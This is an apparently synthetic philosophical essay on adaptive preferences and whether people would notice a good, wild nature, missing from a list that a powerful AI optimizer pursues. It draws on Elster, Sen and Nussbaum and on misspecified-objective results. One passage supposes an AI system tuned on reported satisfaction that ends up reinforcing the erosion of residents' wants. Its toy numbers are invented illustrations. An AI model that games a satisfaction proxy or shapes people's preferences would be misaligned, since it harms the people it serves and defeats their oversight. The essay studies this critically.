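# Adaptive preferences and whether people would notice goods missing from a list

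## Lists of goods and how a missing one might be noticed

An adaptive preference is a want that has adjusted to what a person can have, without the person choosing to adjust it. A girl who grows up where girls do not go to school may never wish for schooling. The political theorist Jon Elster and the economist Amartya Sen brought the subject into philosophy and economics in the 1980s, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later developed it. Sen and Nussbaum were mostly concerned with poverty and the position of women. They argued that if people in bad circumstances learn to want little, asking them how satisfied they are is a poor way to find out how well their lives are going.

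The same adjustment may keep people from noticing that a list of goods is incomplete. Suppose a society, or a powerful AI system acting for it, lists the things that are good for people and then reshapes the world to supply them, but the list leaves something out. A common reply is that people will miss it and add it at the next review. Whether they would depends on how living without it affects their desire for it.

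### What a list of goods is

Medicine is good because it restores health, while friendship seems to be good for people even when it leads to nothing further. Philosophers call friendship an intrinsic good, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry defines a person's well-being as whatever is non-instrumentally good for that person. From here on, a list of goods means a finite set of things held to be good for people in themselves and used as the aim of policy or of an AI system. An omitted good is something good for people that the list leaves out.

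Hedonists think well-being consists in pleasure and the absence of pain, and desire theorists think it consists in people getting what they want. A third family of views, objective list theories, holds that some things are good for us "whether or not we want to have the good things", in Derek Parfit's definition, which *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes. Defenders of these theories disagree about what belongs on the list. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well‐Being*, offers loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure as examples. The psychologist Martin Seligman lists positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, includes ten entries, including bodily health, play and political participation, though she is answering a slightly different question about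 what a just society must secure for every citizen.

A critic can show that a list of goods is incomplete by naming one it leaves out, but this test can never establish that a list is complete, because someone may later name another. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that if someone claims well-being consists only in friendship and pleasure, a critic can defeat the claim by showing that knowledge also makes people better off. A formula that generates the entries would help, and some theorists propose one, such as whatever perfects human nature or whatever meets a basic need. But Rice takes the goods to have no underlying feature in common, and even the theorists with a formula have to rely in the end on reflective judgment, which can be mistaken.

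People can be wrong for centuries about what belongs on a list of goods. Nussbaum's example is a wife's right to refuse her husband intercourse, which for many centuries people did not understand to be a crucial part of bodily integrity. Sen goes further and declines to write a list at all. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004) he warns against a "fixed and final" list, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* article describes his view as being that no list is complete, because a list should always be open to revision. None of this proves that every finite list has a gap. A list might already be complete, but nobody would be in a position to know that it was.

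### A society without wild nature

The example used throughout is a society that supplies its members extremely well with health, safety, comfort, company and entertainment. Its list of goods omits contact with wild nature, such as forests, marshes and animals that nobody keeps.

A list could plausibly omit nature, since neither Rice's examples nor Seligman's five elements mention it. The eighth entry on Nussbaum's list, "Other Species", covers being able to care about animals, plants and the natural world, and to have some relationship with them. The example assumes that Nussbaum is right, though someone might object that forests are good only because they calm people and clean the air, which comfort and health already cover. It also borrows her claim that a nation cannot satisfy the need for one capability by providing a large amount of another, which would mean that no amount of entertainment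 makes up for the marsh.

### Why hard optimization makes an omission worse

Most governments pursue their aims loosely. A health ministry with no interest in forests will still leave most of them standing, because it has no particular reason to clear them and limited ability to do so. For a strong optimizer, any gain in a listed good is enough to justify clearing wild land for a clinic, a theatre or housing, because wildness is not on the list. Some woodland might survive because it cleans the air, but a managed plantation may well do that better.

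Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, offer a way to quantify the difference. An optimizer, in their model, shifts probability toward states of the world that score highly on its objective, and *k* is its optimizing power. In one version, the Boltzmann optimizer, the probability of a state *x* is proportional to *p(x)·e^(k·g(x))*, where *p(x)* is its probability beforehand and *g(x)* is its score. The probabilities don't change when *k* = 0, and nearly all the probability moves to the top-scoring state as *k* grows.

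We can apply this to four invented plans for the society, all equally likely at the start. A neglectful plan leaves the wild land alone but provides bad clinics and unsafe streets. It scores 0.2 on the list and is really worth 0.1 to people. A moderate plan keeps the wild land and provides good services. It scores 0.8 and is worth 0.9. An ambitious plan clears half the wild land, and it scores 0.9 but is worth 0.7. The last plan clears all of it, and it scores 1.0 but is worth 0.4.

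| Optimizing power *k* | Expected score on the list | Expected real worth to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Weak optimization helps because it mostly rules out the neglectful plan, but strong optimization picks the plan that most completely sacrifices the omitted good. The score on the list rises throughout, so anyone watching only the score would see steady improvement.

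The numbers are invented, but general results show the same pattern. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents that pursue a fixed, imperfect objective defined over outcomes. Under their conditions, random or simple behavior is safe (an untrained robot falls over), very capable pursuit is catastrophic, and capability limited by the right amount gives good outcomes. They also argue that writing a safe objective would take a prohibitively large amount of information, which counts against trying to fix the list by making it longer. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study the case closest to a list with a missing good. They prove that if an optimizer converges, it will have driven the attributes left out of its objective to their minimum.

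These results depend on their assumptions. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that extra optimization can be useless without being harmful, and that it becomes harmful when the errors in the measure have heavy enough tails compared with the goal. If supplying the listed goods did not compete with forests for land or money, the forests might be fine. Cross and colleagues report Neth's criticism that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only objectives that leave attributes out, and find conditions under which an objective sensitive to every attribute can still be catastrophic. Even a complete list may therefore lead to bad outcomes if its weights are wrong.

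Cross and colleagues conclude that designers should limit optimization pressure, for instance with "quantilizers", systems that choose from the top share of actions rather than always taking the best one. A designer who does this deliberately follows the list loosely. The more familiar remedy is to keep following the list closely and correct it along the way.

### The reply that people can revise the list

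Few people who propose a list consider it final. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, describes hers as open-ended and subject to ongoing additions or deletions. So the society in the example need not get its list right the first time, as long as it practices deliberative revision, which means periodically discussing what the list lacks and then changing it. This safeguard works only if five events all happen in sequence.

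1. The good declines. The marshes go, then the last of the forests.
2. Someone misses it. To miss a good is to want it or feel its lack, which is more than simply being without it.
3. They say so, in some place where it counts. A person may miss the forest and take the feeling for a private oddity.
4. Discussion recognizes the thing as a good. The others could hear the complaint as a request for better parks or more entertainment, both of which the list already covers.
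5. The list changes, while there is still wild land to protect or some way of bringing it back.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a formal version of the reply that shows which assumptions it depends on. In their model, a human observes the state of the world at regular intervals and gives the robot a new objective, made up of the attributes the human cares about most in that state. If the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the human updates the objective, each round leaves the human better off, until the most important attributes all matter equally.

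The human in this model always sees how things stand, and the human's utility function never changes. In the worked example, a system that recommends content to users, utility is the sum of four attributes and the resource limit applies to the sum of their squares. A neglected attribute therefore counts for more, and one at half its former level matters twice as much per unit of resource. Once diversity of content has been neglected, it becomes valuable enough to return to the list. People with adaptive preferences would instead care less about a thing as it grew scarce, so the second link of the chain would fail just when the decline was worst.

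In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Ingrid Robeyns makes a similar point about real committees. She observes that a group brought up to have low aspirations may democratically choose a list that leaves off capabilities it has told itself are unachievable. She also thinks that scholars can be too quick to see adaptation where there is none, and cites David Clark's review of the development literature, which found only limited support for it. How often the second link fails is still an open empirical question.

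### Capability, adaptive preference and manipulation

A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something. In Sen's example, which Nussbaum repeats, a fasting person and a starving person are equally short of food, but only the fasting person could eat. Similarly, someone who lives beside a forest but never enters it has the capability for contact with nature. If the forest disappears, she loses that capability, but her daily life may not change, so a record of what people do may not show the loss.

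Adaptive preferences come in a narrower and a broader kind. In the narrower kind, which Elster calls "sour grapes", people turn against something because it is out of reach. In the broader kind, the habituation that concerned Sen and Nussbaum, people never come to want something because they have always lived without it. Elster uses a separate term, "character planning", for deliberately training oneself to do without something, such as forests.

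Manipulation requires a second party who intentionally shapes a person's wants through means that bypass the person's reasoning. If an AI system clears the forests and people then lose interest in forests, they have adapted, but if the system floods them with material designed to make forests seem dirty and dangerous so that nobody complains, it has manipulated them. Adaptation and manipulation can produce the same indifference, but a rule against manipulation would not stop adaptation, even if everybody obeyed it.

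### Satisfied, not wanting, not believing

"They'd get used to it" can mean at least three things about the residents: that they stay satisfied with their lives, that they stop wanting contact with wild nature, or that they stop believing such contact is good. People who argue over the claim often switch between these meanings.

How happy people are, what they want and what they believe is worthwhile do not always match. A resident can call herself very happy and still wish she could walk in a wood. Many people believe that learning an instrument is worthwhile but have no desire to do it. People can also want something without believing it is worthwhile, as in Parfit's case of a drug that gives no pleasure but leaves the user with a strong desire for more every morning.

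People can also lack a belief without having given it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an orphan brought up in a monastery and offered the choice of staying a monk or working outside as a cook or gardener. He stays because he has no conception of the other lives. He has formed no view of gardening, not even that it is worthless, and the grandchildren of the people who cleared the forests could be in much the same state.

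A satisfaction survey is weak evidence that nothing is missing from the list, because people can be highly satisfied whatever they want or believe. Lost desire is more serious, because it removes the usual reason for speaking up, but it may not prevent the list from being revised. A resident who has no desire for forests but still believes they are good for people can argue for them at the review. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, keeps many items on her own list that she concedes women over the ages have not wanted for themselves. If residents lose the belief as well, it is hard to see which of them would raise the matter.

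### Three positions

Replies to the worry about omitted goods, and defenses of it, divide into two predictions about people and one claim about value.

- People would stop missing the omitted good, so the review would pass and the list would stay as it was.
- People would go on missing it, even if they could not always say what was wrong, and their discontent would eventually get it onto the list.
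- A good that nobody misses is no loss to anyone, so a list that leaves it out needs no correcting.

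## How people's wants adjust to what they can have

Sour grapes and habituation can both leave people indifferent to a good missing from the list, but they work differently. A society that relies on its next review to catch mistakes would need to account for both.

### The fox and the grapes

Elster used an old fable against utilitarianism in *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982), and a slightly different version of the paper became a chapter of his book *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a hungry fox sees ripe grapes high on a trellis but can't reach them, so he says they are too green and fit only for louts. La Fontaine, whose version Elster prints at the head of the chapter, ends by asking whether this wasn't better than complaining.

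Utilitarians judge an arrangement by how much welfare it produces, and in the version Elster has in mind, welfare means people getting what they want. On that view, keeping the fox away from the grapes causes no loss of welfare, since he thinks they are sour anyway. But he thinks so only because he is convinced that he won't get any. Elster concludes that it is hard to justify excluding the fox by pointing to preferences that the exclusion caused.

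The same difficulty comes up in deciding whether to keep a forest or clear it for theatres. Children might come to prefer whichever they grow up with, and then either plan would satisfy the people who grew up under it. In his preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Richard Holton argues that if people's preferences adapt without limit, whatever we do will satisfy them, so the theory that we should satisfy preferences gives no guidance. He also objects, more simply, that the fox would have done better with the grapes, however good he is at making the best of things.

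A utilitarian who counts enjoyment instead of satisfied wants has an easier reply, because the fox would probably have enjoyed the grapes. That seems right, but someone still has to find out how much, and the fox's own estimate is unreliable now that he has stopped wanting them.

Holton also notes that the fable doesn't quite fit Elster's idea. The fox ends up with a false belief about the grapes, but Elster's term "adaptive preference" covers a change in desire, as if the fox had stopped wanting the grapes while still believing they were sweet. A false belief is fairly easy to correct, at least in principle, because a resident who thinks forests are full of disease can look it up, whereas one who knows what forests are like and doesn't want one has made no factual error.

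### Learning, precommitment and character planning

Many wants change with circumstances for good reasons. Someone who moves from a village to a city and comes to prefer the city may just have learned what cities are like. Elster distinguishes learning from adaptation by what happens if she moves back. If she learned something, she should still prefer the city, since she now knows both, but if she only adjusted, she will return to preferring the village once it is all she has. Elster also describes "counteradaptive" preferences, in which people want whatever they don't have.

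| What explains the preference | In the village | After moving to the city | After moving back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Prefers the village | Prefers the city | Prefers the city |
| Adaptation | Prefers the village | Prefers the city | Prefers the village |
| Counteradaptation | Prefers the city | Prefers the village | Prefers the city |

A reversal isn't a foolproof sign of adaptation. People forget what they have learned, and the woman might prefer the village on her return because an old friend has moved in next door. The bigger problem in the forest society is that testing for a reversal means changing the circumstances back, and nobody can restore a forest for a month if the last one went fifty years ago. A trip to a country that still has forests is probably the closest substitute. A resident who wants forests while abroad but loses interest within a year of coming home fits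 the pattern for adaptation, while one who keeps wanting them seems to have learned something.

Precommitment can also leave a person's wants and options closely matched, but the want comes before the constraint. Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast because he already wants not to follow the Sirens. Elster's earlier book, *Ulysses and the Sirens*, is about people who choose their own constraints, and he presents *Sour Grapes* as the converse, about constraints that shape preferences. If the residents had cleared their forests because they already disliked them, their dislike afterwards would not be adaptive, but a survey taken fifty years later could not show whether the dislike came before or after the clearing.

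Character planners adjust their wants on purpose, and Holton mentions Stoic and Buddhist practices as examples. In an epigraph to Elster's chapter, the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm contrasts this with the fox, whose remark about the grapes would be good Buddhism if he had not reached it through an illusion about them. Elster thinks character planning can be good for a person's autonomy. He also notes that adaptation tends to overshoot, as when the fox came to despise the grapes although he needed only to stop longing for them. Character planners can fit their wants to their possibilities more exactly, usually by thinking better of what they have rather than worse of what they lack.

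Elster writes in his preface to *Sour Grapes* that the book partly corrects his earlier enthusiasm for the idea that people can choose their characters. Some states are hard to reach by trying. A person who tries hard to be natural will fail because she is trying. Someone who tries to forget about forests may have a similar problem. If she succeeds, she presumably still knows what she gave up and why, so she could tell the others at the review.

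Elster also offers a condition that rules out adaptation. If a person wants to do something and knows she is free to do it or not, a lack of alternatives can't explain her want. A resident who happily stays at home, knowing she could visit a nearby forest, meets this condition. Advertising or her upbringing may still have shaped what she wants, but she has not adapted to the absence of forests. A resident with no forest to visit doesn't meet the condition, but this doesn't prove that her indifference is adaptive, because plenty of people would ignore forests anyway. Once all the forests are gone, nobody in the society can meet the condition.

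### Elster's answer to Lukes

Because resignation benefits people in power, one might suspect that they caused it. In *Power*, first published in 1974, Lukes (2005) suggests that the most insidious use of power is to shape what people want and believe so that they never have grievances.

Elster objects that rulers may benefit from their subjects' resignation without having caused it. People can resign themselves without any help, because it spares them the frustration of wanting what they can't get. The benefit to rulers may play no part in explaining why this happens. To show that rulers manipulated their subjects, we would need evidence that they intended to change what people wanted and had some means of doing so.

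This answer follows from a rule that Elster applies throughout his work. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, explains that Elster lets biologists explain an organ by its benefits because natural selection connects those benefits to the organ's existence. Elster finds no equally general mechanism in social life, so he doesn't let social scientists explain an institution merely by showing whom it helps. Brian Barry, reviewing Elster's *Explaining Technical Change* in the London Review of Books, agrees and says that such an explanation could be repaired by showing how the consequences feed back to produce the outcome. Mongin is stricter. He argues that once someone has found such a feedback, it is the whole explanation, and saying that the outcome was beneficial adds nothing.

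A feedback of this kind could arise in the forest society. Suppose an AI system runs the society and its designers adjust it to raise reported satisfaction. Residents who lose interest in forests report being more satisfied, so the designers reinforce whatever the system did that caused the loss of interest. The gain in satisfaction would then help to explain the residents' indifference, although neither the system nor anyone else intended it. Without that intention, this would not count as manipulation, but the residents would not have adjusted entirely on their own either. Elster's argument allows for such a case, provided that someone can show the mechanism at work.

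### Colburn's covert influence

Elster thinks adaptation is bad for people's autonomy because it happens without their awareness. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, agrees with the conclusion but thinks Elster never properly explains it. Elster ends up treating autonomy as whatever remains after we set aside wants that come from bad mechanisms, which can't explain why those mechanisms are bad.

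Colburn also argues that Elster has no satisfactory way of telling adaptation from character planning. Elster calls adaptation a "purely causal process", but character planning has causes too. He says adaptation is unconscious, but so is the way most people come to want food or sleep, and there is nothing wrong with that. Elster's third suggestion is that drives produce adaptation, while character planning comes from "meta-preferences", which are preferences about what to prefer. Colburn answers with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman's upbringing has taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wants to be rid of such disobedient wants. If she manages to suppress her dislike of the dishes, this counts as character planning under Elster's suggestion. Yet her wish to be obedient may itself be an adaptation to a society that offers independent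 women very little.

Colburn proposes that adaptation is bad because the influence on the person is covert, meaning that it could not continue to explain what she wants if she knew about it. Her simply being unaware of it is not enough. He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film and the audience goes out to buy some. If someone tells them about the frames, they will either find another reason for wanting ice cream or disown the desire, so the frames alone will no longer explain a desire they sincerely hold. Likewise, the fox can't explain his preference by the grapes' sourness while aware that his only reason for thinking them sour is that he can't reach them. A character planner knows from the start why her wants are changing, so the influence on her is not covert.

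Colburn thinks autonomy means deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. A person isn't doing this if the real explanation for what she wants is necessarily hidden from her. He admits that someone who has a different idea of autonomy, or no interest in it, has little reason to accept his account.

If Colburn is right about the fox, somebody at the review could simply tell the residents that they look down on forests only because they have none. Any resident who accepted this would have to find another reason for her dislike or give it up. But people are good at finding other reasons, and she could point to the mud or the ticks. Colburn also doesn't claim that exposing the influence brings the old want back, so the fox could admit that the grapes might be sweet and still not want them.

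Colburn's definition also fits the fox better than it fits someone who has gone without a thing from birth. A woman might truthfully say that she never wanted to go to school because no girl in her village went. She knows the explanation, but knowing it doesn't change what she wants. The influence on her isn't covert by Colburn's definition, yet hers is the sort of case that worried Sen.

### Sen and lifelong habituation

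In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), Sen lists people who may learn to take pleasure in very little: the beggar without hope, the landless labourer, the housewife under her husband's control, and the person long out of work. Constant longing would make it harder for them to get through each day. He therefore distrusts measures of happiness and satisfied desire, which will understate deprivation most where it has lasted longest. His best-known evidence is a 1944 Indian survey in which far fewer widows than widowers complained of poor health.

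The fox wanted the grapes before he called them sour, so an observer could compare his wants before and after. In many of Sen's cases there is no earlier want to compare, so Elster's comparison can't be made unless someone first improves the person's circumstances and sees whether their wants change. People can also get used to lacking something without thinking badly of it. A woman who has never wanted schooling for herself may think it good for other people.

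Sen's examples are mostly about contentment, however, so they are only weak evidence that people have stopped wanting what they lack. A labourer who enjoys an evening with his friends might say at once that he wanted land of his own, if asked about land rather than about his mood.

### Vasanti, Jayamma and the women near Mahabubnagar

Nussbaum describes women she met in India who had come to accept their situation. One of them, Vasanti, stayed for years with a husband who drank, gambled and beat her. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot. According to Nussbaum, she did not think of herself as having rights that her husband was violating.

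Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln. The men did lighter work for more pay and had chances of promotion that she lacked. Her husband spent his wages on himself, while she supported the children and did all the housework. Nussbaum writes that Jayamma didn't see any of this as wrong. She accepted it as how things were and didn't waste energy getting upset about what she couldn't change.

Jayamma's case is awkward for Colburn's account. She seems well aware that she puts up with unequal pay because she sees no prospect of anything else, and knowing this doesn't disturb her. Colburn could reply that the reason the arrangement doesn't look unjust to her is still hidden from her. That may be true, but it is harder to show than the fox's mistake about the grapes.

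The third case is a whole village in a desert area near Mahabubnagar, in Andhra Pradesh, where Nussbaum spoke with severely malnourished women who had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this. They knew no other way of living and did not consider themselves malnourished or their surroundings unhealthy. After the programme, they petitioned the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They also kept flies off their food and washed more often. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they answered almost in chorus that they were cleaner now.

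Anyone who had measured only the women's satisfaction might have recorded the programme as a failure, since they had much more to complain about afterwards. They also began to want things well before they had them. They were still asking for electricity and clean water when Nussbaum met them, so learning that a better life was possible may have been enough to make them want these things. If these wants last, the change would count as learning under Elster's test, and Nussbaum claims that people who come to have such goods don't go back to being content without them.

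The case is suggestive, but the evidence is thin. Nobody seems to have recorded what the women wanted before the programme began, and Nussbaum's account comes from later conversations. Women who didn't protest may have wanted change but believed that protest was useless. The programme's organizers already knew that clean water and food were good for people, which gave them a reason to go to the village and say so. The forest society would lack this advantage, because if wild nature is missing from the list everyone works from, it is less clear who would organize a similar programme.

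### Why Nussbaum needs a list

Nussbaum thinks Elster's account is too broad. As a child she wanted to be a great opera singer, and in time she adjusted her hopes to her voice. Most children who want to fly like birds get over it. These changes are usually unplanned and happen because the thing is out of reach, so it seems Elster would have to call the resulting preferences adaptive. But there is nothing bad about them, and an adult who still longed to fly would probably be worse off. According to Nussbaum, the would-be singer differs from the women near Mahabubnagar because clean water matters to any decent human life and a career in opera doesn't. We therefore need a theory of which goods are central to say which adaptations are bad.

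Nussbaum uses her own list of capabilities to decide which habituated preferences should count. If people have a habituated preference against having something on the list, such as literacy or political rights, society should disregard it when deciding what to provide, but should count an equally habituated preference for a listed item. Some existing preferences, she writes, are "actually bad bases for social policy". Habit shapes nearly everything people want, so she can't throw out every habituated preference and has to choose between them on other grounds, even though the result looks like a double standard.

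The rule is less overbearing than it may sound, because Nussbaum asks governments to provide capabilities and leaves people free not to use them. Under her list, the forest society's government would have to keep a forest open even if most residents said they didn't want one, but nobody would have to go in.

Elster has a reasonable answer to Nussbaum's opera example. The would-be singer's resignation may be harmless, but it doesn't prove that she lost nothing, and it would hardly justify an opera house in refusing to hear her sing. Elster is asking what a preference can justify, while Nussbaum is asking which preferences a government should act on, so her example doesn't show that Elster's worry is mistaken.

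The rule protects only what is already listed, which is a serious limitation when the list is incomplete. In the forest society, wild nature isn't on the list, so the residents' indifference to it counts in full. Their habituated wish for another theatre also counts, since entertainment is on the list. Someone who already knew that nature belonged on the list could use the rule to set the indifference aside, but they wouldn't need the review to discover that nature was missing.

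Elster's and Colburn's tests can be used without a list of goods. Reviewers could ask whether the residents' indifference would survive living near a forest, or learning why they are indifferent, without first deciding whether forests are good for anyone. But as Nussbaum's criticism implies, the same questions would also flag everyone who has given up on singing or flying, and the reviewers couldn't tell which of these many people are missing something good without realizing it.

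### Three routes to not missing a good

These accounts describe at least three ways in which a person can come not to miss something.

A person can give up a want they once had, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. After the forests are cleared, a retired forester might persuade himself that he never much liked them because of the mud. He remembers forests well enough to compare life with and without them, and walking in one again might bring the want back. Until then, he could do harm at the review, because he may speak against forests with some authority.

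Some people never form the want at all, as in Sen's cases of lifelong habituation. Residents born after the forests were cleared may have seen pictures of them and know roughly what they were, but have little desire for one. They might not object if somebody proposed adding forests to the list, but they are unlikely to propose it themselves.

Finally, people may not want something because they lack the concept they would need to want it. Vasanti had no idea of herself as someone with rights, and the women near Mahabubnagar did not think of themselves as malnourished. People who lack the concept can still feel that something is wrong. Vasanti knew she was suffering, but she could not describe the abuse as an injustice that somebody ought to stop. In the forest society, a resident who felt nothing wrong would not ask for anything, while one who felt restless indoors might ask for bigger windows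 or a new film, which the others could provide without learning anything about forests.

In the forest society, these changes would probably happen in order. The adults who watched the clearing would give up the want, their children might never form it, and after several generations people might not have much idea what "wild" used to mean. Ten years after the clearing, a reviewer could still interview people who grew up with forests, even if some of them now claimed not to care. After a hundred years, she would have to find someone from elsewhere or consult old books.

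## The case that people would stop missing an omitted good

How long residents keep wanting forests matters mainly relative to when someone asks them. If the society reviews its list every ten years and people take forty years to lose interest, the first few reviewers will hear a lot about forests, but if people lose interest within eight years, the reviewers may hear nothing. The argument that reviewers would hear nothing combines a result about optimization with a claim about psychology.

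1. A powerful system that pursues a list of goods will reduce a good that the list leaves out.
2. As the good declines, people's wants adjust to what remains.
3. The adjustment is fast and complete enough that few people miss the good at the time of any review.
4. Reviewers add a good to the list only if a fair number of people miss it.
5. So the reviewers leave the list as it is, and the good goes on declining.

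All four premises are at least partly empirical. A theorem supports the claim that optimization reduces omitted goods, but only for worlds that meet its assumptions. Psychologists can measure whether wants adjust, how fast and how far. Reviewers' decisions depend on the rules they work under, which a society could change. The conclusion is a prediction and doesn't settle how bad the loss would be, so someone who thought forests were worthless could accept the whole argument without being troubled.

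### Why an optimizer runs down what the list omits

In the model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use, the world has *L* attributes that a person cares about, and a robot pursues an objective that depends on only *J* of them, where *J* is smaller than *L*. Their theorem about omitted attributes needs four assumptions:

- The robot's score rises whenever any listed attribute rises, however much of it there is already.
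- All the attributes draw on the same limited capacity, and more of any attribute always uses up more of it.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The robot eventually reaches the best score available, and the world settles into a fixed state.

If some forest is still standing once the world has settled, the robot could clear a little of it and use the freed capacity for a little more housing. The new state would score higher, so the robot had not reached its best score. The same reasoning applies to whatever forest remains, down to the floor.

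In their content-recommendation example, the squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100, so an even split gives each attribute 5, for a total utility of 20. Suppose the designers list only ad revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can fall below zero. They then get the highest listed score by raising those two to about 7.1 each and letting content diversity and community well-being fall to zero. The combined score of the two listed attributes rises from 10 to about 14.1, while total utility falls from 20 to about 14.1.

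These assumptions can fail in real societies. If people want only so many theatres, a system that has built that many has no reason to clear more land for them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves call the result unsurprising and add that the final state may not be bad. Guaranteeing unlimited harm requires two further conditions. Any large enough change must leave the world in a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum possible value. For forests, the minimum is no forests, and people disagree about how bad that would be. However, the argument about reviews requires only a decline, not a catastrophe.

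The proof doesn't use the person's own utility function, so it holds however the residents' wants change. It shows only that the forest eventually disappears, not how many years that takes. The number of years greatly affects whether anyone complains.

### How this happens without manipulation

Suppose the system publishes its plans in full and each year turns one percent of the original wild land into housing and clinics. The residents get the housing and clinics they expected. A woman who used to walk in a wood is sad for a while after it is cleared, then finds another way to spend her Sundays, partly because it is unpleasant to keep wanting what you can't have. Her children never knew that wood. At the ten-year review, an official asks people what their lives lack, and they answer truthfully that they can't think of much. Nobody has lied to them or fed them propaganda, so an auditor checking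 for either would find nothing wrong.

The system has no particular incentive to change what people want either. Its score depends on how much health, safety, comfort, company and entertainment it supplies. A resident who misses the marsh lowers the score only if missing it makes her ill or uncomfortable.

If it does, helping her get over losing the marsh counts as a service, because comfort is on the list. A counsellor who gently talked her out of her grief would be doing what good counsellors do, and she might well have asked for it. If she knew and consented, this would be closer to character planning than to manipulation, but she would still say less about marshes at the next review.

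The listed goods may also speed up adaptation in more ordinary ways. A wood gave people quiet, exercise and something to look at, which a soundproof flat, a good gym and a wildlife film can partly replace. People with these substitutes notice less often that the wood has gone. People also tend to work out what is missing from their lives because they feel bad and want to know why, so if a society relieves restlessness quickly, they may stop looking before they find the cause.

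All of this is conjecture, and comfort could have the opposite effect. Comfortable people have time to think about what else they want, including things like marshes that someone in pain is unlikely to worry about.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how growth and rising wealth could hide a loss of influence. Consumers influence what the economy produces by spending money, which most of them earn by working. If AI systems replaced their labor, people might still live well on returns from capital or on a basic income, while making fewer and fewer of the economy's decisions. Kulveit and colleagues think this would be an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fell below today's. They don't claim that people would stop wanting influence, but someone whose income rises every year would see little in daily life to suggest that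 anything is wrong.

### A model with invented numbers

Whether the residents complain depends on how fast the forest disappears compared with how fast they get used to the loss. A small model with invented numbers illustrates this. The amount of wild nature, *x*, and the reference level, *r*, which is the amount people are used to, both start at 100. Each year *x* changes first, people feel a loss of *r − x*, and then *r* moves a fraction *a* = 0.2 of the way toward *x*. People complain when the felt loss is above 10.

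Suppose clearing wild nature lowers *x* by 1 point a year. In the first year the felt loss is 1. By the next year, a fifth of that has worn off and further clearing has added another point, which makes 1.8. The felt loss keeps rising more and more slowly but never exceeds 1/0.2 = 5, because at 5 the amount wearing off each year would equal the amount added. Nobody has complained even after fifty years, when half the wild nature is gone.

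If the society instead clears half the land at once, the felt loss is 50 and everybody complains. The felt loss then shrinks by a fifth each year, to 10.5 after seven years and 8.4 after eight. If the first review takes place in year ten, the felt loss will be 5.4 and the reviewers will hear no complaints, even though the residents objected when the land was cleared.

These results assume that people eventually adapt fully. Suppose instead that the reference level settles 30% of the way from the current level to the original one. After a sudden loss of 50 points, it would settle at 65, leaving a permanent felt loss of 15 that every review would detect. Under the steady decline, the felt loss would pass 10 in the twenty-second year, with 78 points of wild nature left.

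| Year of review | Steady decline, full adaptation | Steady decline, partial adaptation | Sudden loss, full adaptation | Sudden loss, partial adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 18.8 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 9.5 | 0.6 | 15.4 |
| 30 | 5.0 | 12.5 | 0.1 | 15.0 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 18.5 | 0.0 | 15.0 |

With full adaptation, the largest felt loss under a steady decline is the yearly decline divided by *a*. At 2 points a year, the felt loss rises toward 10 but never passes it, so all the wild nature could disappear over fifty years without a complaint. At 3 points a year, people would complain in the fifth year. They would also complain if they adapted more slowly. With *a* at 0.05 and a decline of 1 point a year, the felt loss would pass 10 in the fourteenth year, when 86 points remained.

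The argument is more sensitive to how completely people adapt. Suppose they adapt as quickly as before, but the reference level settles 6% of the way back toward the original. If the forest declined by 1 point a year, people would first complain in the eighty-ninth year, with 11 points left. A small permanent attachment is therefore enough to make people complain eventually, but possibly too late to save much. To defend the argument, someone has to show either that almost nothing of the old want survives, or that what survives stays too weak to matter while there is still a forest to protect.

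The model uses the same reference level for everyone, which is unrealistic because older residents remember more. We can roughly estimate the effect of generational turnover by assuming that no individual ever adapts, but that each year newcomers who take the current forest as normal replace a fiftieth of the population. The average reference level then follows the same equation with *a* = 0.02, and a decline of 1 point a year would push the average felt loss past 10 in the twelfth year. Replacement alone could hide a decline of only about 0.2 points a year. At that rate, losing half the wild nature would take 250 years. A faster decline would stay hidden only if individuals also adapted during their lives.

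### Why residents may endorse an incomplete list

A reviewer who knew about adaptation might want to disregard the residents' indifference to forests, but Nussbaum's test for harmful adaptation lets the reviewer disregard indifference only to goods already on the list.

The difficulty is more general than the forest example. Imagine a second society that has magnificent forests and lists wild nature as a good, but omits play. After a generation or two, its people are solemn and don't mind. The first society's list includes play under entertainment. If its reviewers visited the second society, they would find that people there had adapted to a life without play and would disregard their contentment. The second society's reviewers would likewise disregard the first society's contentment without forests. Each group could apply the same test in the same way, find the other's mistake, and still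 approve its own list.

People may come to endorse whichever incomplete list of goods they live under. This is less likely when they can't adapt to the omission. For example, they would reject a list that left out food the first time they reviewed it. The lists to worry about are therefore those that omit goods people can get used to living without.
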